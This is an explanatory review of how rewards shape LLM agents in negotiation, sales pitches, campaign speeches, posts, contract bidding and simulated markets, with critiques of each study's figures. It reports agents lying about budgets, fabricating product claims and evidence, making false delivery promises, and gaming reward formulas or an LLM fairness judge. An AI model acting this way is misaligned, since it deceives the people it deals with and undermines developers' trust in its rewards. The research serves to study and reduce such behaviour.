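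This explanation fits some results better than others. The larger seller increased its own average share of the surplus by closing more often. Sellers trained by imitation took at most 68% of the surplus in any price range, so one that closed 49.3% of its deals averaged no more than 34% of the available surplus. After reinforcement learning, the larger seller averaged about 40%.

The smaller buyer's results are harder to explain. Against GPT-4.1, imitation raised its deal rate from 53.5% to 69.8% and its share of the surplus from 22.4% to 40.8%. Reinforcement learning then cut the share to 20.4% without raising the deal rate, so the buyer's average gain fell from about 0.28 of the surplus to at most 0.14. A missing penalty for losses can't explain this drop, because taking a smaller share without making more deals also lowers *U*. Either the training failed to maximise the reward, or the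 1.5 points available for formatting and consistency outweighed the lost surplus.

The 6.5% rate of losing sales against o3-mini is 26 sales, compared with 16 for the untrained model, and chance could produce a gap of that size. The drop to one or two losing sales after imitation and the rebound afterwards are much less likely to be due to chance. But under the same reward, the larger seller made losing sales in at most 0.25% of these negotiations at every stage, so the cut-off at zero removed a reason to refuse losses without making every model accept them. Bergemann and colleagues recommend an explicit penalty for deals beyond the agent's reservation price, though they did not train a model with one.

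### Counting the loss

The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained had such a penalty. For a purchase at price *P*, its reward was

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|,

where *B* is the buyer's budget and *C* the seller's cost. The program limited the result to between −1 and 1, and no deal earned 0. In the negotiation over a $56 budget described earlier, the item was a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. Buying it for $30 earned the trained buyer 0.79, while the untrained buyer paid the full $56 and earned 0.

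When the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, any purchase earns a reward of −1. With a budget of $9 and a cost of $10, for example, a price of $10 gives (9 − 10) / 1 = −1, and a price of $15 gives −6, which the program raises to −1. Liu and colleagues describe this as a directional penalty, but it is the same for a small overspend as for a large one. Refusing is still the better choice, since no deal earns 0.

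Training raised the average reward from 0.024 to 0.826 in negotiations where a deal was possible. Where none was possible, the reward rose from −0.438 towards zero, which Liu and colleagues interpret as the buyer learning to walk away. The evidence shows more clearly that the buyer learned not to overpay. A negotiation earned zero whether the buyer walked away, the seller quit or the six turns ran out, and conversations remained longer when no deal was possible than when one was. Because the seller could not sell below cost, a buyer that kept within its budget would avoid a bad deal even if it did not recognise that no acceptable deal was possible.

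A reward of zero for no deal also left the buyer free to try very low offers. Liu and colleagues divide the buyer's uneven progress, described earlier, into four phases: greed, deadlock, concession and persuasion. With a large penalty for no deal, deadlock would have reduced the buyer's reward much more, and the buyer might have abandoned low offers before it learned to use them successfully. Its conversations grew longer in the last phase, and Liu and colleagues credit its success there to more persuasive language. However, it may also have learned a better sequence of offers. They could test this by sending the seller the trained buyer's offers with the untrained buyer's messages, or with no messages.

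### Larger models and the seller's share

The next table compares the trained buyer with larger models, each bargaining against the same seller. The seller's share is the part of the surplus in completed deals that the buyer did not get.

| Buyer | Parameters | Average reward | Deals | Buyer's share | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, untrained | 30 billion | 0.01 | 73.4% | 24% | 76% |
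| Qwen3, trained | 30 billion | 0.77 | 92.0% | 84% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | not published | 0.40 | 91.8% | 44% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1 trillion | 0.34 | 91.2% | 37% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 671 billion | 0.32 | 91.8% | 33% | 67% |

The trained buyer closed about as many deals as the three larger models, so nearly all of its lead came from paying less. Unlike the larger models, it had also practised against this seller.

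Training cut the seller's share of the surplus in completed deals from 76% to 16%. The seller gained from reaching agreement more often, but not nearly enough to make up for the lower prices. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, the seller's average gain fell from about 0.56 of the surplus to 0.15. More deals created more value in total, and the buyer took all of the increase as well as most of what the seller used to get.

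Pleading did little to protect the seller. When Liu and colleagues told the seller to act desperate and beg for a better price, the trained buyer still earned an average reward of 0.70. GPT-5.4 earned 0.38 against the same seller, although it closed more deals (89% compared with 77%). Liu and colleagues treat the larger models' softness as a weakness, which they call artificial empathy. It may well be a weakness for the buyer's owner. But if the seller were a person in real difficulty, many people would want an agent to respond to that, and this reward gives it no incentive to do so.

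### A penalty for failing to agree

Tabacof and Joglekar scored failure more harshly. Their sellers negotiated contracts with 7 to 10 terms, and the reward was

*r* = *V* − 0.05*m* − 0.05 × max(0, *n* − 9) / 3.

If the parties agreed, *V* was the contract's value to the seller, from 0 for the worst contract the game allowed to 1 for the best. If they did not agree, *V* was −0.3. The other two terms are small penalties that depend on *m*, the fraction of the seller's turns that the program could not read, and *n*, the number of rounds, up to 12.

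Even the worst contract therefore earned more than no deal. A seller could still gain by refusing an offer, but only if a better one followed. Suppose it could accept a contract worth 0.5 now or hold out for one worth 0.7. To break even by holding out, it would need a 71% chance of getting the better contract if no deal earned 0, and an 80% chance with the penalty.

This game has no equivalent of the $9 offer, because it sets no reservation price below which the seller would lose money. The results therefore can't show whether the penalty would push a seller to accept deals at a loss. A company that used the same formula for sellers with real costs, or with other customers waiting, would need to score each contract against those costs or the deals it could make with those customers. Otherwise it could train the sellers to accept contracts that leave it worse off than no deal.

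The test buyers were Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, neither of which took part in training. Each score in the table is an average over 1,152 negotiations, with a failed negotiation counted as −0.3.

| Seller's parameters | Untrained score | Trained at the original rate | Trained at triple the rate | Deals before training | Deals at the original rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 | 93.9% | 90.9% |
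| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 | 100% | 100% |

Tabacof and Joglekar also had the two models that played the test buyers act as sellers, and the models scored 0.515 and 0.504. The 12-billion-parameter seller scored higher than both after training, but it had already scored slightly higher before training.

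Before training, the three larger sellers already reached a deal almost every time, so the penalty could hardly teach them to agree more often. It may have kept them from becoming too stubborn as they learned to ask for more, but Tabacof and Joglekar used only one penalty size, chosen in advance, so they can't say how much it contributed.

Training the smallest seller at the original rate raised the average value of its completed deals from 0.469 to 0.496 but also caused more negotiations to fail. If failed negotiations had counted as 0, the seller's score would have risen by about 0.011, but the penalty reduced that gain to almost nothing.

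A penalty of 0.3 did not always prevent stubbornness either. When Tabacof and Joglekar trained the smallest seller at ten times the original rate, its deal rate fell to 87.6%, while the average value of its completed deals rose to 0.582. In the negotiations that failed, it repeated the same refusal to concede on all twelve turns. The penalty lowered its average score by about 0.04, much less than the seller gained from better contracts.

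### The losses these rewards leave out

All three rewards depend on the agent's own result, along with some formatting or consistency rules. At best they keep the agent from accepting a loss, but none of them penalises it for causing the other side a loss. A buyer rewarded only for its own savings would get a higher reward if a seller whose cost is $10 sold for $9 than if the seller refused to go below $10. Liu and colleagues avoided this by having their program stop the seller from going below cost.

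Bergemann and colleagues show what can happen without that safeguard in a tournament between five models with no special training. Some scenarios had no deal that could suit both sides. When OpenAI's o3 was the buyer in these negotiations, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. o3 exceeded its own budget in at most 0.5% of them against any opponent, so a penalty on the agent's own losses would have had almost nothing to correct in o3's behavior.

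The rewards don't depend on honest persuasion either. In the cologne negotiation, the untrained buyer truthfully told the seller that $56 was its maximum, while the trained buyer lied about its limit. The seller had also bluffed, claiming it couldn't go below $30 when its cost was $23.24. The trained buyer's lie may have helped it get the $30 price, but a plain offer might have worked too, since the seller had already named that figure.

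None of the three studies measured honesty. Bergemann and colleagues' program checks every binding offer against the agent's limit but doesn't score the messages. They also recommended pressure tactics to every model in the instructions, which would make it harder to attribute any misleading claims to the reward.

A developer could protect both sides from losses by giving a reward of −1 whenever either party trades beyond its reservation price. This would be easy to add in a simulation, where she knows both prices. The buyer would then have no reason to push the seller, whose minimum is $10, down to $9, but it could still earn nearly the full reward by lying about its budget and paying $10.01.

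## Selling, campaigning and posting: training on the audience's choice

In the negotiations described so far, the other party could refuse a bad offer. An advertiser instead competes with a rival for a customer, who reads both advertisements and picks one. A developer can use that choice as a reward, training the agent on whichever message the audience prefers. The agent then learns to win approval, whether or not the customer gets a better product.

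### Twenty votes on two messages

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models in this way to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. The title is their name for competitive success that comes with a loss of truthfulness or safety.

Each task starts from a source text, which is an Amazon description of an electronic product, the biography of a candidate for the US Congress, or a news article. The model writes two messages about it, each after private reasoning. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then plays 20 characters, each defined mainly by a short biography from a dataset of film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character comments on the two messages and chooses which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like. The characters don't see the source text, so they can't check the messages against it.

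In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou keep the message that most characters chose and train the model to imitate it, along with the reasoning behind it. They discard the other message. This amounts to a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, so a narrow majority counts as much as a unanimous vote. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the 20 comments, which may explain what the characters liked. It minimises

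*L* = −log π(*w* | *a*) − Σ log π(*t*ᵢ | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂),

where *a* is the source text, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two messages, *w* is the winner, *t*ᵢ is the comment from character *i*, and π is the probability that the model gives to a text. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term. Neither term depends on whether the winning message agrees with the source text.

### Gains and harms together

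El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 source texts for each task. Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new texts, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. In the table, the gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points. The harm rates are averages over three runs of the check, with relative changes in brackets.

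| Task | Model and method | Gain | Misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation | Populist language (speeches) or unsafe encouragement (posts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% (+57.1%) | not measured |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | +0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% (+39.6%) | not measured |
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% (+5.7%) | not measured |
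| Sales | Llama, text feedback | +5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14.0%) | not measured |
| Speeches | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +2.41 | 5.70% → 6.97% (+22.3%) | 26.69% → 30.01% (+12.5%) |
| Speeches | Qwen, text feedback | +3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% (+26.8%) | 26.69% → 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| Speeches | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +4.16 | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) | 23.02% → 24.45% (+6.2%) |
| Speeches | Llama, text feedback | +4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8.5%) |
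| Posts | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +5.44 | 1.66% → 3.97% (+139.2%) | 1.60% → 1.69% (+5.6%) |
| Posts | Qwen, text feedback | +7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% (+188.6%) | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| Posts | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +2.82 | 7.78% → 6.64% (−14.7%) | 0.98% → 1.24% (+26.5%) |
| Posts | Llama, text feedback | +2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% (−28.9%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+39.8%) |

All twelve trained models won more often than they lost, though Qwen's sales pitches barely did. Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The two exceptions were for disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell with both training methods. It was still more common than in Qwen's posts, even after Qwen's rate had nearly tripled. Training on votes reinforces whatever the audience favours, and Llama's more popular posts may have contained fewer invented figures, which could explain the fall.

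### The pairings in the abstract

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. Llama gained 6.26 points with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from text feedback, where the gain was 5.93 points. The 4.9% election gain came from Llama with text feedback, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populist language came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. Only the social media figures all come from one model and method, Qwen with text feedback. El and Zou kept the same pairings in their abstract for ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

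In sales, the abstract pairs the larger gain with the larger harm, but no single trained Llama produced both. Correct pairings would still show a gain and a harm in every task. The abstract also mixes units. The 6.3% gain is a difference in percentage points, while the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is a relative change, equal to 0.32 percentage points. Total sales could not rise, because every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products.

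The 14.0% rise, from about 23 flagged pitches to 27 out of 1,024, is also too small to distinguish from chance. In two of the three runs, GPT-4o flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training, so all of the rise comes from the third run. The increase in Qwen's disinformation on social media is much clearer, from about 17 posts to 49.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. All the trained models again won more often than they lost, but harm fell in 7 of the 20 comparisons. Populist language and misrepresentation rose for both models with both methods. Llama with text feedback gained 7.09 points while its misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every run after training had a higher misrepresentation rate than any run before training. This result is better evidence for the claim about sales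 than the figures in the abstract.

### What GPT-4o was looking for

The disinformation check flags messages containing numbers or quantitative claims that are not in the source text. One trained model's post put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78. The check can catch that, but it would miss an invented quotation and would also flag a true figure taken from another source.

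For sales, GPT-4o had to decide whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive business conduct. El and Zou's example of misrepresentation is a pitch that described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description never mentioned. Asking GPT-4o to compare the pitch with the description would have tested for false claims more directly.

Human labels matched GPT-4o's on 18 of 20 examples for each of four measures and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. But 20 examples are too few to show whether GPT-4o wrongly flags 1% of honest pitches, an error rate that would matter when it flags only 2% or 3% of pitches.

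The flagged messages account for only a small part of the gains. GPT-4o flagged 2.60% of Llama's pitches after text feedback. If all of these won their contests, when half would have won anyway, they would add 1.3 points to the overall win rate, which actually rose by 5.93. By the same calculation, flagged posts account for at most 2.4 points of Qwen's 7.51-point gain. The rest must come from better writing, mild exaggeration or false claims that GPT-4o missed.

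Other models also rely more on emphasis than on fabrication when they sell. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others, but fabricated claims only 3 points more often.

### Real readers and instructions to be truthful

The DeepLearning.AI commentary *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* describes a significant limitation: a few simulated characters stand in for a large human audience. El and Zou tested part of this concern by showing 38 people pairs of sales pitches, one from before training and one from after. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 answers (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate in simulation.

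This is good evidence that the gain in appeal carries over to people, though weaker than the published *p*-value of about 0.0002 suggests. That calculation treats all 925 answers as independent, but they covered only 49 pairs of pitches, and each person judged about half of the pairs. The test also can't show whether people prefer misleading pitches, because only about one of the trained model's 49 pitches would have been flagged as misleading at a rate of 2.60%.

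The instructions already told the models to keep sales pitches true to the product description, speeches true to the biography and posts true to the facts. Harm usually rose anyway, because training still taught the models to imitate messages that broke the instruction if they won the vote. El and Zou did not train a comparison model without the instruction, so the instruction may still have limited the harm.

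Instructions to be honest can also fail when models receive no further training. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) told language models in a simulated marketplace to write honest product listings, then pressured them to outsell rivals. Depending on the model, 63% to 80% of listings contained fabrications.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

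An agent can also learn from an audience without any change to its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents competed for a client's contract in 50 scenarios. In one, the client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but would charge $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both limits.

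The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders write. After a session, an agent reviews what both sides wrote and whether it won, works out what it could have done better, and rewrites its own instructions. Ying and colleagues call this self-evolution and let the agent do it once.

They define deception as strategic behaviour that intentionally misleads others to improve the chance of winning. They measure it by having another copy of GPT-4o compare each statement with the bidder's private profile and count the discrepancies. This detects false claims but does not establish intent. The table shows the results before and after the rewrite, all under instructions that neither allowed nor forbade deception.

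| Model | Contests won | Sessions with a false claim | False claims per session | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.02 → 3.42 | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.54 → 3.78 | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 | 64% → 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.26 → 3.64 | 36% → 48% |
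| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.06 → 3.54 | 54% → 70% |

Win rates and all three measures of deception rose for every model. But before training, the agents already made false claims in most sessions and still lost almost every contest, so lying alone did not win contracts. The models whose lying increased most also did not have the largest gains in wins. DeepSeek had the largest rise in turns with a false claim and the smallest rise in wins, while Qwen won far more often with only 0.12 more false claims per session. The agents may have learned which false promises mattered to the client, or how to write a better proposal.

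The starting win rates are hard to interpret. They match the published results for contests in which each bidder submits a single proposal. No model won more than 10% of those contests as either the first or the second bidder, although the client had to name a winner every time. With one proposal per session, the share of sessions with a false claim should also equal the share of turns with one, but for Qwen it was 88% of sessions and 52% of turns. If the agents faced a different kind of contest after the rewrite, some of the improvement could come from the change of format.

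Ying and colleagues also used ten of the scenarios to test agents whose reflection instructions told them not to lie. One of these agents, Gemini, won every contest. The test cannot show how well honesty performs, because these agents told more lies in total, though in fewer turns, and their bidding instructions still allowed them to misrepresent themselves. Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 without such guidance. Ying and colleagues define this count as "deception intensity", yet they conclude from the increase that winning honestly takes more intense rhetoric.

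The study's claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy also goes beyond the evidence. In game theory, the term means that once most players use a strategy, a rare alternative cannot do better and spread. The researchers let one bidder rewrite its instructions once. To test the claim, they would need to follow a population of deceptive bidders and a few honest ones over many rounds.

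This kind of learning differs from El and Zou's training, a distinction that *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) also draws. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights using about a thousand winning messages, and the model doesn't have to explain why they won. The change remains when a developer gives the model new instructions, and she can't tell from the weights what it has learned. A rewritten instruction can come from a single loss and depends on the model's guess about why it lost. The developer can read and delete the new text, but an agent that rewrites its instructions after every contest could pick up a bad habit within a day.

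### Approval when nobody can check

In both studies, the agent could change only what it said. El and Zou's customers believed they were choosing between two products, but both pitches described the same one, such as the silicone watch case. Their votes therefore carried no information about which product was better, and training on them could improve only the writing.

Approval is a proxy for what the developer presumably wants, a satisfied customer or an informed voter. It works reasonably well when the audience can check what it reads. When it can't, an unsupported claim wins as many votes as a true one with the same wording, and a seller can always invent a claim more attractive than the true ones. Ying and colleagues made this problem worse by telling the client to consider whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet its requirements. A false promise to finish in 14 days met a criterion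 that an honest estimate of 21 days failed.

Together, the two studies suggest that optimising for approval can increase false claims when the audience cannot verify them. The size of the effect varies widely, though, and in Llama's posts false claims decreased. The results don't establish that competition itself is the cause, because neither study trained an agent for approval without a rival.

Other experiments suggest that training can increase unjustified claims even without a rival. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined two Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The share of responses with an unjustified positive claim rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was negative. These increases are far larger than any that El and Zou found.

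In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. They rewarded the models mainly for how much they increased a simulated juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. When that belief started at 10%, training raised Qwen3-8B's average increase from 37 to 86 percentage points. Claims based on invented evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six.

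Logical arguments also tended to go with larger changes in the juror's belief, so the reward did not favour dishonesty alone. Some of the invented claims may not have been lies. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether these claims were true, later versions were worse than earlier ones at recognising the same claims as unsupported. Training for persuasion had apparently made the models less able to tell what the evidence contained.

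### Adding truth to the reward

El and Zou suggest checking for harmful behaviour during training. The simplest way would be to discard any winning message that contradicts its source text. If GPT-4o's rates are roughly right, this would remove only a few dozen of the 1,024 winning sales pitches, so the trained model's pitches should lose little of their appeal. But with the existing disinformation check, a model could learn to avoid numbers and invent other details.

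Of the remedies Wei and colleagues tested, the best balance between persuasion and honesty came from combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a small amount of training on honest examples, and a reward penalty for misconduct. No single measure worked as well alone. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest, presumably because false claims could still earn a reward even when the models could recognise them.

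Reinforcement learning did less well in customer-service dialogues. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* found that training a model to imitate responses selected for honesty reduced how often it lied. Reinforcement learning with an honesty reward lowered the rate by only 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change.

All of these remedies need someone who knows the truth. Yang and colleagues tried to do without that by using customer complaints. Their marketplace lowers a seller's reputation by

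*P* = *c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ),

where *D* is the complaint rate, *r* the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* the strength of the penalty. The threshold τ allows for customers who complain by mistake. With their values of τ = 0.075 and λ = 3.6, a seller with complaints from 7% of buyers loses nothing. At a complaint rate of 17.5%, a seller with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.28*c* and one with a perfect reputation loses 0.46*c*. The penalty rises with reputation because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so each complaint is likely to stand for more deception.

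The language models did not respond to this penalty as a rational seller would. Stating the rule in their instructions did not make them correct themselves the way a short note did. The note appeared only after their reputation had fallen, and it told them to reconsider what might have lost them sales. With the note, they fabricated much less, while models whose reputation never fell kept fabricating. The penalty still depends on buyers discovering that they have been misled. A customer can see that a watch case isn't silicone, but may never find out that a cream sold as "clinically tested" was not.

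## Adding a penalty for inequality or a fairness score

A developer who cares about how the gains are split can add a penalty for uneven results, or a judge's fairness score, to the reward. The penalty that Chawla and colleagues used in a task of dividing books, hats and balls has the same form as an older economic model of human behaviour.

### Envy and guilt

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people share fairly evenly when two of them bargain but accept very uneven results in competitive markets. They proposed that some people care how their own payoff compares with other people's. If such a person receives *x* and the other receives *y*, the result is worth

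*U* = *x* − α × max(0, *y* − *x*) − β × max(0, *x* − *y*).

Researchers often call the α term envy, which penalizes having less than the other person, and the β term guilt, which penalizes having more. In larger groups, each term averages the person's gaps with everyone else, and gaps among the others don't count.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β. Someone with a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a person who has less. Someone with a β of 1 would throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead. Fehr and Schmidt consider this implausible, so they keep β below 1, but they set no upper limit on α. A person with an α of 4 would give up a dollar to make a richer person lose $1.25.

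In the ultimatum game, envy affects the responder's decision and guilt affects the proposer's. A responder who accepts a share *s* below one half gains *s* but loses α(1 − 2*s*) to envy, so refusing is better if *s* is below α/(1 + 2α). That threshold is one third when α is 1 and four ninths when α is 4. Because an envious responder will refuse low offers, even a selfish proposer has to offer more. Guilt changes the proposer's choice directly. If β is above 0.5, the threshold calculated earlier for the pie, the proposer offers half to any responder. With the weights Chawla and colleagues used, an agent in the pie bargain would propose an even split and refuse anything below 30%.

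An agent with only the envy term refuses to be exploited but takes as much as it can when it is ahead, so it is not fair in any ordinary sense.

### Inequality as an early warning

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) applied both terms to games where agents gain now by acting in ways that hurt the group later. In overfishing, for example, each boat earns more today by taking more fish, but if every boat does so, the stock collapses. It is hard for an agent that learns only from its own catch to connect the collapse, by trial and error, to choices it made long before.

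Guilt directly reduces the temptation to take more than others. Suppose one boat can catch three more fish than each of the others. With a β of 0.5, the extra catch is worth only 1.5 to it. In games that allow punishment, envy gives agents that fall behind a reason to punish whoever is taking too much. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* describes the penalty as an "early warning system". It arrives as soon as one agent pulls ahead, so that agent can learn restraint without waiting for the collapse.

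Comparing agents' rewards day by day can exaggerate inequality when the rewards arrive at different times. If one boat lands ten fish on Monday and another lands ten on Tuesday, a daily comparison penalises both boats on both days, although their total catches are equal. A developer can instead compare running totals in which older rewards count for less. If each day's total is 0.9 times the previous total plus the new catch, the boats' totals on Tuesday are 9 and 10, so the gap falls from ten fish on Monday to one.

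An inequality penalty can protect a shared resource when a few agents overuse it, but not when all of them overuse it equally. If every boat overfishes by the same amount, there are no gaps between them, so neither term penalises anyone, even as the stock collapses.

### A separate reward for equal payoffs

Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, gave agents one reward for money and another for fairness. Two simulated players played the ultimatum game repeatedly, in fixed roles as proposer and responder. The proposer offered 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the pie. The responder chose the minimum it would accept from the same three numbers, without seeing the offer.

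Each player keeps two tables of estimated long-run rewards. One records money, and the other records a fairness reward *r*, which both players receive whenever their payoffs are equal. The player adds the tables together as

*Q* = (1 − ω)*Q*_money + ω*Q*_fairness,

where ω is the weight on fairness, and picks the action with the highest total. Its tables depend on what both players chose in the previous round. In 1% of rounds it picks at random instead, so that it keeps exploring.

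The players were already fairly even-handed with no weight on fairness, choosing 0.5 about 85% of the time. Adding the fairness reward raised the proposer's rate to almost 100%. The responder's behaviour changed direction twice. The table describes the results for *r* = 0.2, except for the last row, which applies to any *r*.

| Weight on fairness | Proposer's offer | Responder's minimum |
|---|---|---|
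| 0.2 | mostly 0.5, sometimes 0.3 | mostly 0.5, sometimes 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 more often than 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 more often than 0.3 |
| close to 1 | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 about equally often |

When the fairness reward has a low weight, the responder has a good reason to insist on half, because the proposer can see the responder's last minimum. If it was 0.3, the proposer tends to offer 0.3 next. Above a weight of about 0.3, the fairness reward stops the proposer from doing this, so a low minimum is safe. It also has a small advantage. The proposer still makes a low offer by accident about once in 300 rounds, and a responder with a minimum of 0.3 accepts that offer and keeps the money. Zhang and colleagues call this forgiving.

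The return to a stricter minimum, which they interpret as a renewed commitment to fairness, comes from rewarding refusals. When the responder refuses, both players get nothing, and both earn the fairness reward because their payoffs are equal. In a single round, accepting an accidental offer of 0.3 is worth 0.3(1 − ω), while refusing it is worth *r*ω. With *r* at 0.2, refusing becomes better once the weight ω passes 0.6, which fits the switch between 0.5 and 0.8 in the table. A larger *r* makes the switch happen at a lower weight, as it also did in the simulations.

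This flaw becomes serious when the weight is close to 1. The responder asks for 0.8 about a third of the time while the proposer offers 0.5, so the deal fails but still earns the full fairness reward. Zhang and colleagues could avoid this by giving the fairness reward only for completed deals. Refusing an accidental low offer would then earn nothing, so the responder would probably keep accepting such offers at high weights.

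In a second version, the proposer was rewarded only for money and could see only its own last offer, not the responder's minimum. Both players settled on 0.3 when the responder's fairness weight was small and on 0.5 when it was large. Rewarding only the responder for fairness can thus be enough to make a selfish proposer offer half, much as a selfish training partner taught compromise in the experiment by Chawla and colleagues. Hiding the responder's minimum also changed the offers, and by more than the fairness reward did in the main experiment. With no fairness reward for either player, offers were even about 85% of the time in the original version and almost never in this one.

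### A language model as the judge

Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues (2025), in *FairMarket-RL*, asked a language model to score fairness. Their case study is a simulated local energy market with two sellers and one buyer. Each seller posts a price from 1 to 10 and a quantity, and the buyer decides how much to take from each. After every round, a program sends the language model a summary of prices, quantities, profits, margins, unsold stock and unmet demand. The model returns two scores from 0 to 1, one for fairness to the buyer (*B*) and one for fairness between the sellers (*F*). A seller's reward is

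*R* = (*p* − *c*)*q* − *gU* − *hL* + λ₁*w*₁*B* + λ₂*w*₂*Fs*,

where *p* is its price, *c* the cost per unit, *q* the number of units it sells, *U* the buyer's unmet demand, *L* the seller's unsold stock and *s* its share of all units sold. The buyer's reward is

*R* = −*M* − *gU* + λ₁*w*₁*B*,

where *M* is the money it spends. The constants *g* and *h* set the penalties, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the size of the two fairness bonuses.

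The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ phase in the bonuses so that the agents learn to trade at a profit before fairness counts in full. Over 20,000 rounds of training, λ₁ rises from 0 to 1 in the first 4,000, and λ₂ does the same between rounds 6,000 and 16,000. Jadhav and colleagues kept both at zero for the baseline.

| Measure | With fairness scores | Without | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness to the buyer | 0.88 | 0.35–0.40 | at least 0.80 |
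| Fairness between sellers | 0.87 | 0.35–0.40 | at least 0.80 |
| Demand met | in full in 92.1% of rounds | about 70% | at least 90% |
| Sellers' profits | margins of 24–26% | second seller earned about 35% more | margins of 20–30% |
| Largest share of sales | 57% | not reported | at most 60% |

The same language model supplied both the reward and the final scores, so the first two rows show only that the agents learned to get higher scores from that model. The margins and sales shares are better evidence because they come from the trading record. They suggest that the two sellers ended up in similar positions, but reveal little about whether the buyer got a fair deal. The buyer could spend up to 7.6 per unit of demand. At a 25% markup, a unit that costs 4 sells for 5, so the seller gains 1 and the buyer 2.6. At the same markup, a unit that costs 5.6 sells for 7, so the seller gains 1.4 and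 the buyer only 0.6. Jadhav and colleagues could have calculated and reported this division of the surplus as an independent measure.

The agents exchange only numbers, so they can't flatter the judge or argue with it, but they can still exploit the formula. The bonus for fairness between sellers goes mostly to whoever sells more. If the sellers split the market evenly and the judge gives them a fairness score of 0.87, each receives half of that, or 0.435, before weighting. A seller that takes 60% of the market receives a larger bonus unless the score falls to 0.725 or lower, and it also earns the profit on its extra sales. The judge therefore has to lower the score quite steeply for inequality just to cancel the incentive the formula creates.

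The size of the weights also matters, but Jadhav and colleagues don't give *w*₁ or *w*₂. A seller that raises its price by 1 earns 20 more if the buyer still buys 20 units. The score for fairness to the buyer can fall by at most 1, so the drop can outweigh that gain only if *w*₁ is above 20.

Some of the published results don't fit the published setup. One seller holds 8 to 25 units, the other holds 10 to 30, and the buyer wants 20 to 50. If each number in these ranges is equally likely, the combined stock covers the demand in only about 56% of rounds, so the agents could not have met it in full in the reported 92.1%. If 92.1% is instead the average share of demand met, it is still slightly above the limit of about 90% that the stock allows.

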